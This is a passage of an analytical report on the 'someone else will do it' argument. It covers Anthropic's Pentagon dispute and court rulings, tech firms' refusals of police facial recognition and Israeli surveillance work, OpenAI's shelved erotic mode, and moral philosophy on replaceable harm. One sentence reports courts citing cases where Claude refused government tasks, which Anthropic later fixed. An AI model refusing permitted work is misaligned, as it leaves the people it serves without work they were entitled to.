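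Anthropic might have grown faster without the designation, so those numbers don't prove that the dispute cost it nothing. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that by November Anthropic was claiming billions in lost business. But the dispute didn't frighten investors away. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange, a record for a stock market listing.

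The Department of Commerce caused another disruption on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the department lifted the order on June 30.

It is unclear whether this had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, so counting the lost sales as a cost of the refusal would be a guess. Some analysts thought the controls were meant to keep the Chinese government away from Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, while others found the process opaque.

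### What refusing brought

The public reaction favoured Anthropic. On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and users were reportedly uninstalling ChatGPT. The Congressional Research Service thinks the government's actions contributed to Claude's popularity. Nobody has shown how many of the new users kept using Claude or paid for it, and there is little basis for crediting them with much of Anthropic's growth by May.

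Staff at rival firms also supported Anthropic. Besides the open letter described earlier, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the appeals court in Washington on 13 March, and 38 employees of major AI companies did the same in the California case. They acted as individuals, and some risked annoying employers that were negotiating with the Pentagon. They argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing the dangers of AI.

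Tech workers' support for Anthropic changed little about who accepted the work. Bloomberg Government reported that they had urged Amazon and Microsoft to follow Anthropic's example, but on 1 May the Pentagon announced classified deals with both, as well as with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. The Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "any lawful use" (Barnes, 2026, *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work*).

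### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, had given it no chance to respond before punishing it, and had misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She cancelled the designation under that law, along with Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

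The government based its explanation on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access models already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

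Lin didn't believe the contract terms had caused this distrust. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years and praised the results. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael was still trying to make a deal after the designation. The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March.

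The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, instead refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges wrote that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than letting the Pentagon manage its own AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

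According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates that change its behaviour, and did not require any malice on Anthropic's part. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those refusals.

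OpenAI, Google and xAI also train and update their own models, but Anthropic stood apart by refusing the Pentagon's terms. In their April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges called that refusal the impetus for the designation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The fear seems reasonable. The court didn't hold that every refusal makes a supplier a risk, but its ruling gives firms little idea of which refusals would.

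The two rulings cover different restrictions, so both can be in effect. The Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems, but it can't forbid its contractors from doing business with Anthropic elsewhere. Contractors that use Claude in military work could still breach their contracts.

Neither case is over. The government said it would appeal the California ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case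 Next?* that it would grant the rehearing. Morse relies mainly on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small number for a forecast.

On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview, in which he said Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two exceptions in the court's account, and hard to reconcile with Claude's role in the Maven system. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

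### How much the rivals mattered

Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth could threaten to replace Claude because xAI had already agreed to his terms, and he told Amodei that other suppliers were available. Without a willing rival, the Pentagon would have had to accept the exceptions, compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or do without a leading model on its classified networks.

But the threat was much stronger in the long run than it was that week. On 24 February, Claude was still the only frontier model on those networks. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only if he needed Claude, and the six-month phase-out also suggests that he did. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite the ban.

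The Pentagon soon cleared Anthropic's competitors, but Anthropic regained some leverage with a better model. After it announced Mythos in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. The government was seeking Anthropic's help while treating it as a threat. How easily a customer can replace an AI developer may change with each new model.

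It is less clear that competition explains why OpenAI accepted. OpenAI gave other reasons, including the military's need for strong models and a wish to ease the conflict between the government and the AI companies. It says it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI was also already moving into military work before Anthropic refused. The Intercept found that OpenAI had agreed to expand its existing Pentagon contract on 6 February, and Axios reported that all three rivals were negotiating over classified work before the break. Anthropic's exit may have hastened the deal, which would fit Altman's admission that it was rushed, but OpenAI might well have signed anyway.

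### Punishment by the customer

The contract was worth under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing it alone would have cost the company very little. The government made the refusal expensive by trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers, which put billions of dollars at risk, at least ten times the contract's maximum value. The race models in the previous sections don't include this kind of penalty, because in them a firm that holds back loses only what its rivals gain.

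Axios reported that Amodei's public statement infuriated officials partly because they thought it was aimed at engineers at rival firms, who might share his concerns and make it harder for the Pentagon to work with those firms. If this is accurate, officials believed that one firm's refusal could lead to others. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, probably for the companies still negotiating.

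This creates a difficulty for firms in an assurance game. A public refusal shows rivals that they wouldn't be refusing alone, but if Lin is right, Anthropic was punished because its refusal was public. A quiet refusal, like the one OpenAI says it made of the "minimal refusal rates" clause, may be safer, but it leaves rivals unsure whether they would be refusing alone.

Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing publicly because it had fast-growing commercial sales and the courts limited the damage from Hegseth's wider ban. A smaller company with the same objections might not survive long enough to win in court. A designation like Anthropic's could bankrupt the firms in Bowne's survey that earned most of their revenue from the Pentagon.

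## Does the same happen with policing, surveillance and consumer products?

When large technology companies turned away police forces and an Israeli intelligence unit, those customers also had other suppliers. Unlike the Pentagon, they didn't try to stop others from buying from the companies that refused. Consumer products are different because there is no single buyer for a rival to win. Competition may even have made it easier for OpenAI to drop a plan for erotic conversations in ChatGPT in 2026.

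### Facial recognition for police

In its December 2018 blog post *Facial recognition*, Microsoft warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" that would make technology companies choose between social responsibility and market success. It wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019, before the technology spread too far to control. Such laws would have served Microsoft's interests as well as its principles, because they could have stopped competitors from taking the customers it turned down.

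Microsoft has refused some facial-recognition sales without a law requiring it to. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said it had rejected a California law enforcement agency that wanted the software in officers' cars and body cameras, according to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*. GeekWire reported that the agency wanted to scan faces "anytime they pulled anyone over", and that Microsoft had also refused a foreign city that wanted the software for cameras in public spaces. Smith named neither customer, so outsiders can't tell whether they bought something similar elsewhere.

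In June 2020, during protests over police killings of unarmed Black Americans, three large companies restricted their facial recognition products within a week. IBM said it would stop selling the technology for the foreseeable future. Amazon then barred police from using Rekognition, its image analysis service, for a year. A day later, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", as Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*.

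This looks like an assurance game, in which each company found it easier to refuse once another had. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies facial recognition, told Consumer Reports that IBM's exit had the benefit of "increasing the pressure on others to do better right away". But all three companies faced the same protests, so they might have made the same decisions without watching each other.

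Police could easily do without the tech giants' facial recognition. Clearview AI, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling to police, and executives at several smaller vendors said politics was behind their larger rivals' decisions not to sell. *Tech giants face off with police* cites Wall Street Journal figures that Clearview had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada. The Japanese company NEC supplied 20 law enforcement agencies, and the French company Idemia worked with the New York police. A policy associate at Georgetown University told the Journal that companies people have never heard of held most of the contracts, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

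The specialists also had less reason to fear losing staff and customers, which was the penalty for accepting alone in the earlier two-firm example. Amazon and Microsoft needed to keep their engineers and had millions of other customers who might object. Clearview focused on law enforcement, so it had few other customers to offend and depended on the police for most of its business. Three large firms that trust each other can all refuse, but that changes little if a fourth firm faces no penalty for accepting.

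None of the three companies seems to have given up much money. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* cites TechCrunch's suggestion that facial recognition earned IBM little if any revenue, and IBM's business trailed its competitors'. Microsoft had already been turning away some police customers. Amazon probably had the most to lose, since state and local police were using Rekognition, but Consumer Reports noted that it hadn't said it would stop working with federal clients such as the FBI and immigration officials. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that a company would refuse work its profits depended on.

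Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that IBM signed a contract to provide the technology in Britain, which broke its announcement in spirit if not in letter. Amazon and Microsoft had both said they would return to the police market if the government put limits on it. Democrats in Congress introduced a bill that same week to stop police from running facial recognition on body camera footage without a warrant, but Congress never passed it. The lack of a law gave Amazon and Microsoft a reason to stay out, while the specialist companies kept selling without national limits.

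Amazon's ban also applies to a type of customer rather than to a use. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents, that the Israeli military had put about 3.5 million photos of Palestinians on Amazon's cloud to analyse them with Rekognition. The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians* reports that this had been going on since at least early 2024, and that the military first used the software to look for hostages and identify suspected militants. Amazon called its meetings with Israeli soldiers "routine customer engagement". It also told The Guardian that it could not see what customers run on its systems, although the documents indicate that the military had informed it in early 2024 (La Notizia, *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian*).

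### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has gone further than Amazon in limiting the Israeli military's use of its services, but it was also in a weaker position in Israel, having lost the government's cloud contract, Project Nimbus, to Amazon and Google in 2021. They accepted terms that bar them from suspending Israel's service even if Israel breaks their rules, and The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* says this was reportedly part of the reason they beat Microsoft.

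The same year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency. The unit went on to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because it lacked the capacity to store them itself. An internal slogan for the project was "A million calls an hour", according to the Guardian's account, reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

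Losing Nimbus may have made Microsoft more willing to accept this work. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft appointed Alon Haimovich to run its Israeli office partly because he was well known for selling to government and the company wanted to keep and expand that business despite losing the tender. He left in May 2026, after head office investigated whether the Israeli managers had been open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. The appointment is one of the clearer signs in these cases that a firm's competitive position affected what it accepted, but it is circumstantial, because nobody has reported Nadella or Haimovich giving competition as a reason, and the project began before Haimovich took over.

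In May 2025, after public criticism and an internal review, Microsoft said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August, and Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades.

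Smith also thanked The Guardian, because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. Microsoft promises not to look at what customers store, so its investigators examined only its own business records. A supplier that keeps such a promise can be unaware of a forbidden use until somebody leaks it. Secrecy inside the company made such uses harder to detect. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* says engineers on the project were asked not to mention Unit 8200 by name.

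Before Microsoft cut the services, employees disrupted company events in May and protesters occupied Smith's office in August. Ynet reports that a group of 60 investors also demanded a report on human rights violations involving Microsoft's products. But employees had been protesting for months without getting the contract changed, and Microsoft cut the services only after The Guardian published its evidence. Ynet adds a commercial reason, which is that the calls were on servers in Europe and so exposed Microsoft to lawsuits and regulatory fines. Investors as a whole weren't insistent, and in December shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026).

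The refusal probably didn't end the surveillance. Sources told The Guardian that the unit had moved the calls, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands in early August, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Moving that much data in a week would take a steady 106 gigabits per second, so some of it may already have been copied. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and that the military's capabilities were undamaged. Those officials had reason to play down the damage, and neither Amazon nor the military confirmed the plan to The Guardian.

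Replacing Microsoft completely was harder than moving the recordings. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported at the time that there was no easy alternative and that transferring the data, adapting to a new platform and retraining staff could take months. The military's own cloud system was separate from Nimbus. So the unit may have temporarily lost some of its ability to search and analyse calls, but no public account measures this.

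Over the following months Microsoft lost a good deal of business in Israel. By May 2026, according to estimates reported by Globes, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Refusing cost Microsoft revenue, but a company of its size can easily absorb the loss.

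Microsoft still sells software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's Ministry of Defense, as it acknowledged in June 2026 in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. In that final account, Microsoft left the September findings unchanged and promised stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews of existing ones and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. These changes could matter more than the cut-off, since a firm can refuse a project more easily before a customer has built its systems around it.

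Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that the case shows cloud companies have gained the power to limit state surveillance. He also warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. Later events fit this warning better than his main argument, because after Microsoft's refusal the ministry had more reason to choose suppliers that were less likely to refuse. It moved work to Amazon and Google, whose government contract makes it much harder for them to cut off service. Ynet names Oracle as another candidate, because its leaders openly support Israel and the company seems less vulnerable to political pressure.

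The winners faced less pressure to change. EFF, an American digital rights group, says Amazon ignored its letters about the Israeli contract. It says Google repeatedly promised to answer its questions but took no meaningful action for more than a year and a half.

### Sexual content and companion chatbots

Millions of people decide separately whether to use chatbots that flirt or write erotica, so these products have no customer like the Pentagon or Unit 8200. A company can offer such features without anyone asking it to.

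xAI went furthest among the well-known developers. It gave Grok a "Spicy mode" for sexual images and, in July 2025, flirtatious animated companions. In January 2026 there was a scandal over people using Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, as Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* recounts. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into Musk's social network X, where Grok posts its images, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

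As with its early acceptance of the Pentagon's terms, xAI may have acted out of conviction or because it was behind. A permissive product can get a company noticed when its competitors have far more users.

OpenAI's decision is easier to examine because its staff and advisers did object. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and said he wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He didn't mention rivals, but he knew that sexual features could attract users. In an interview with Cleo Abram that August, he had cited the absence of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of OpenAI putting other things ahead of growth. OpenAI may have been responding to xAI, which had launched its companions three months before the announcement, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

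The objections were about harm to the users themselves. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) reports that advisers feared people would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and that one warned OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) says that failures in age checks could have let millions of minors reach explicit content.

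OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes this as the company's third major product reversal in a week, after it closed its Sora video app and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through. OpenAI wants to study the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the feature, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

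Published explanations differ on why OpenAI dropped its plans for ChatGPT's adult mode. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that OpenAI told the press it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it gave for closing Sora. Tech Newsday links that shift to growing competition from Anthropic and Google. Most of this coverage relies on one Financial Times report with anonymous sources, so we can't tell from it how much each reason counted. A company would rather cite a change of focus than its advisers' fears for users' lives, but the business reason is believable because OpenAI also closed Sora, which wasn't about erotica.

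If so, competition helped to stop a doubtful project. Rivals were competing with OpenAI for people who use AI at work, and erotica would have taken staff and computing power away from that contest. In the two-firm example from the start of this report, suppose a firm that refuses the contract can use the freed staff to earn an extra 4 on other work. If its rival refuses, it gets 4 by refusing and 3 by accepting. If its rival accepts, it gets 1 by refusing and −2 by accepting. Refusing is better either way, as it is whenever the other work brings in more than 3. A firm with good alternatives is more likely to be in that position than a start-up with one customer.

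### Comparing the three cases

| | Police facial recognition | Israeli military cloud | Erotic chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who refused** | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| **Who met the demand** | Specialists that already held most contracts | Reportedly Amazon and Google | xAI, among others |
| **What refusing cost** | Probably little | A significant part of the customer's cloud business | Possible growth, at an unknown scale |
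| **What accepting cost** | No visible loss of police customers | Protests and criticism | Investigations and temporary national bans for xAI |
| **Role of law** | No national limits in the United States | European privacy law put Microsoft at risk | Regulators acted on images of real people |

Police and military customers could replace a supplier, although Unit 8200 needed more time than a police department did. People who want an erotic chatbot can likewise use Grok, but many ChatGPT users would have tried the feature only because it appeared in an app they already had. They include the teenagers whom OpenAI's age checks might have let through. OpenAI's decision therefore probably prevented some harm.

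The buyers also wanted different things. Police forces and armies want fewer restrictions, and in Israel they moved their business towards suppliers that imposed fewer. This matches the emissions study described earlier, in which garages that failed cars lost customers. A consumer company also answers to parents, advertisers and app stores, and some of them dislike what its keenest users want. Thurrott suggests that OpenAI had good reason to avoid the kind of trouble Grok had caused xAI. A scandal at a permissive rival can therefore make other firms more careful, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

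Law didn't end competition in any of the three markets, but it changed where some of the work was done. European rules gave Microsoft a reason to worry about recordings held in the Netherlands. Under Nimbus, Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel, which Globes says was meant to keep government and security data away from foreign regulators. The photos that the military reportedly analysed with Rekognition are in one of those centres, near Tel Aviv. Microsoft had asked in 2018 for laws that would stop competitors from undercutting responsible firms. But if a customer can choose where to keep its data, a law in one country or region may only give it another reason to take the work elsewhere.

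## Is "someone else will do it" a good reason to accept?

It can be, when many equally capable rivals are ready to take the work and few people think the work is wrong. Otherwise the replacement argument is usually weaker than the firms that use it suggest. A firm that relies on it has to believe all of the following:

1. If we refuse this project, a rival will do it.
2. The rival will do at least as much harm as we would.
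3. If refusing doesn't reduce the harm, we have no moral reason to refuse.

The argument that a firm has no moral reason to refuse a project because someone else will do it rests on two claims. The first is a prediction about what rivals will do, which evidence can support or undermine. The second is the moral claim that a firm has a reason to refuse only if refusing would reduce harm. Companies rarely state this second claim, but without it their predictions don't show what they should do.

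### How much harm a refusal prevents

Suppose a project would do harm *H* if the firm accepted it. If the firm refuses, a rival takes over with probability *r* and does harm *H′*. On average, refusing prevents

*H* − *r* × *H′*.

Suppose accepting a project would cause 100 units of harm (*H* = 100), and there is a 90% chance that a rival would take it if the developer refused (*r* = 0.9). If the rival would do the same harm, refusing prevents 100 − 90 = 10 units on average. If the rival is less careful and would do 120, refusing adds 8 units, because 100 − 108 = −8. If the rival's product is worse at the objectionable job and would do only 60, refusing prevents 100 − 54 = 46.

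Suppose a developer would do 100 units of harm by accepting a project, and *r* is the probability that a rival takes it if the developer refuses. If the rival would do equal harm, refusing reduces expected harm unless replacement is certain. If the rival would do 120 units, refusing reduces expected harm only when *r* is below 100/120, or about 83%. Small errors in *r* therefore matter a lot. In the equal-harm case, a manager who rounds 90% up to 100% will conclude that refusing is pointless, when it would prevent 10 units of expected harm. Managers often have a fee at stake, which gives them a motive to round up.

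The number of rivals matters too. If three rivals would each accept with a probability of 50%, independently of each other, the chance *r* that at least one accepts is 87.5%. With seven such rivals it is 99.2%. Rivals also watch each other, so a public refusal may change their decisions. If it lowered each of the three rivals' probability of accepting to 40%, *r* would fall to 78.4%, and the chance that no rival accepts would rise from 12.5% to 21.6%. If the refusal instead made the contract look like an easy win and raised the probability to 60%, the chance that no rival accepts would fall to 6.4%.

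Replacement also takes time. If the harm is spread evenly over five years and a rival needs one year to take over, refusing prevents 20 of the 100 even when replacement is certain. The calculation leaves out that the delay may also give lawmakers time to act or the customer time to lose interest. But if the project also does good, as Maven's supporters said it did, the delay prevents some of that good too.

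### Do rivals really step in?

In most of the refusals described so far, a rival was willing to do the work. Maven continued after Google left, Anthropic's competitors signed with the Pentagon within weeks, and police forces hardly needed new suppliers because specialists already held most of the contracts. So *r* looks high for military and police customers. But replacement was often slow. The Pentagon, for example, gave itself six months to phase out Claude.

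The public record probably overstates *r*, because journalists are more likely to report that an important customer lost one supplier and found another than that a customer found no replacement. The two customers that Microsoft turned away over facial recognition may be cases where nobody else stepped in.

Arms exporters have used the same defence for much longer. In 2019, when members of Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the Trump administration replied that someone else would sell the weapons, according to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023). Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, has made a similar argument, according to Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*.

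The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions the assumption that a buyer cut off from American weapons will quickly find another supplier, because many factors affect whether switching is worth the cost. For example, an air force that flies one country's jets also depends on that country for spare parts and training. *They say*, the Campaign Against Arms Trade's guide to answering British MPs, also denies that buyers could easily replace British weapons. The group wants to end the arms trade, so it has as much reason to understate how easily buyers could switch as ministers who promote exports have to overstate it.

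AI models are probably easier to replace than fighter jets, since a customer can often connect its software to a rival's model. Security clearance makes switching harder because vetting a new supplier can take many months, as it did with Anthropic.

A seller can sometimes also change what its rivals do. The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?* discusses British sales of tear gas to Hong Kong, which could also buy it from the United States. If Britain thought it would be better for Hong Kong's authorities not to have tear gas, it could have tried to persuade its American allies to stop selling it. Instead it assumed American sales would continue and used them to justify its own. An AI firm that is sure its rivals will accept a contract can make the same mistake, particularly if it has never said publicly that it would rather refuse.

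### What the simple calculation leaves out

The best-known philosophical treatment of the argument is Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). It begins with a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't research chemical weapons, but takes a job doing so because someone else would take it if he didn't. If that defence works, it is hard to think of a wrong it wouldn't excuse, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

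Glover also judges actions by their consequences, but he objects that the scientist has left out most of them. A scientist who refuses can look for useful work instead, while the rival who gets the weapons job probably wouldn't have chosen other work for its social value. Accepting makes the research more respectable among colleagues, and refusing on principle makes it a little less so. A scientist who has refused can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

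He also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to do it slowly and badly. That plan requires constant deception, which is hard to confine to one part of a person's life, and the scientist may come to despise himself.

How much these effects matter depends on who refuses. Glover remarks that a decision by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make an enormous difference. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might rightly conclude that it is better, on balance, to accept. The leading AI developers are more like Russell, while a small contractor that turns down one client is closer to the obscure scientist. Anthropic's refusal led hundreds of employees at rival firms to support it publicly, although their employers signed with the Pentagon anyway.

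Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". When a small party loses votes, people see less point in voting for it, so it loses more. Contract terms could loosen in the same way, because each supplier that drops a limit makes it harder for the next one to insist on it. Nobody can say in advance which acceptance will start a spiral, but a firm that is asked early on to accept looser terms should consider that risk.

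A firm may also argue that its part in a project is small. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each of whom has 100 beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit takes a noticeable amount from anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a surveillance system in which one company stores the calls, another transcribes them and a third supplies the model that searches them.

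Glover is less impressed by the objection that it is unfair to benefit from other people's restraint. He argues that not voting, unlike not helping to push a car, doesn't make anyone else work harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. The objection applies to AI firms even on Glover's terms, because a firm that accepts while its rival refuses does burden the rival, as in the earlier two-firm example.

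### Doing the harm yourself

Bernard Williams described a harder case in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George is a chemist with poor health, small children and few job prospects. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on without George, and that the man likely to get the job instead would pursue it with more zeal.

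In the formula, George's rival has a higher *H′* and *r* is close to 1, so refusing makes things worse. Judged only by consequences, George should take the job. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that a morality that requires George to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that efficient destroys his integrity.

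Glover discusses a related idea from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Glover's main objection is that other people may suffer when someone refuses in order to keep their own hands clean. He also thinks we confuse judging people with judging actions, since we can admire someone's honesty or hatred of killing and still think it led them to the wrong decision. Finally, Solzhenitsyn's principle assumes that doing harm is worse than knowingly allowing it, which Glover doubts.

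His strongest example is another of Williams's cases. A traveller in South America can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself, and if he refuses, soldiers will shoot all twenty. Even Williams claimed only that accepting isn't obviously right, not that the traveller must refuse.

Most firms that use the replacement argument are not in the position of Williams's traveller. If the rival would do exactly the same harm, refusing does not make the victims worse off. The objection about clean hands then has no force, and even a weak moral reason not to take part is enough reason to refuse, unless the fee matters morally, as it might for George's children or a small firm's staff. The replacement argument is a better answer to Williams when the rival would do more harm, but the firm then has to show that the rival would. Whether careful firms do such work better is a separate question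 about influence.

A company probably cannot have integrity in Williams's sense, but its employees can. An engineer at Google who objects to military work faces a choice much like George's, although most Google engineers could find another job more easily than he could.

A sale can also send a message, even if another seller would have stepped in. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen discusses the "inconsequence argument", the claim that selling arms to an oppressive regime leaves its victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been, and argues that it often fails to justify the sale. The title suggests the reason is that a seller can express indifference to the victims even if the regime would have got the same weapons elsewhere. A developer that supplies a model to a secret police force could express the same indifference.

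### What firms do together

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm can be right that its rival will accept, even though both would be better off if both refused. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask a firm that accepts for this reason what would happen if everyone did the same, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. "What if every scientist worked on chemical weapons?" sounds alarming. But a scientist can describe his act as accepting a job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and if everyone did that, the amount of research would stay the same.

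Derek Parfit studied cases where several people cause one harm. In one case, two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man's shot changed the outcome, yet both men acted wrongly. Parfit's explanation was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This principle could apply to a firm that supplied a surveillance programme alongside a rival that could have run it alone.

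When two gunmen shoot the same victim, each can at least point out that the other also fired. A firm that accepts a harmful project on the grounds that a rival would otherwise take it has a weaker defence, because the rival hasn't done anything yet and the firm is the only one doing harm.

In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier explanation. He now thought that we never need to appeal to what people do together, and that people should choose the act with the greatest expected good, given what they have reason to believe about others.

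He compares such situations to a landscape in which higher ground means a better outcome. Two people can be in a flat valley, where neither can reach higher ground alone. Two firms are in this position when either would do the same harm if the other refused. A firm that refuses alone leaves the victims no better or worse off, but if the other firm unexpectedly refuses too, there is no harm. As long as there is some chance of that, refusing lowers the expected harm.

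Two people can also be on a lower peak, where either would make things worse by moving alone, but both would do better on a higher peak. This resembles a project where the rival is less careful. If the firm would do 100 units of harm and the rival 120, the firm reduces expected harm by refusing only if the chance that the rival also refuses is above one in six. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, a chance below about 83% that the rival accepts.

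When a project needs many people or several suppliers, one refusal might be enough to stop it. Kagan (2011) discusses acts that do harm when enough people perform them, although no single act seems to matter. If there is a threshold, someone's act must cross it. Suppose a project can survive 24 resignations but not 25. If an engineer doesn't know how many colleagues will leave, there is a small chance that their own resignation will stop the project and prevent all the harm it would do.

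### When everyone else is doing it

Businesses also defend doubtful work by pointing out that their competitors already do it. Green (1991), in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, distinguishes justifications from excuses. A justified act deserves no blame, while we withhold blame for an excusable act, even though it is wrong, because of something like ignorance or incapacity.

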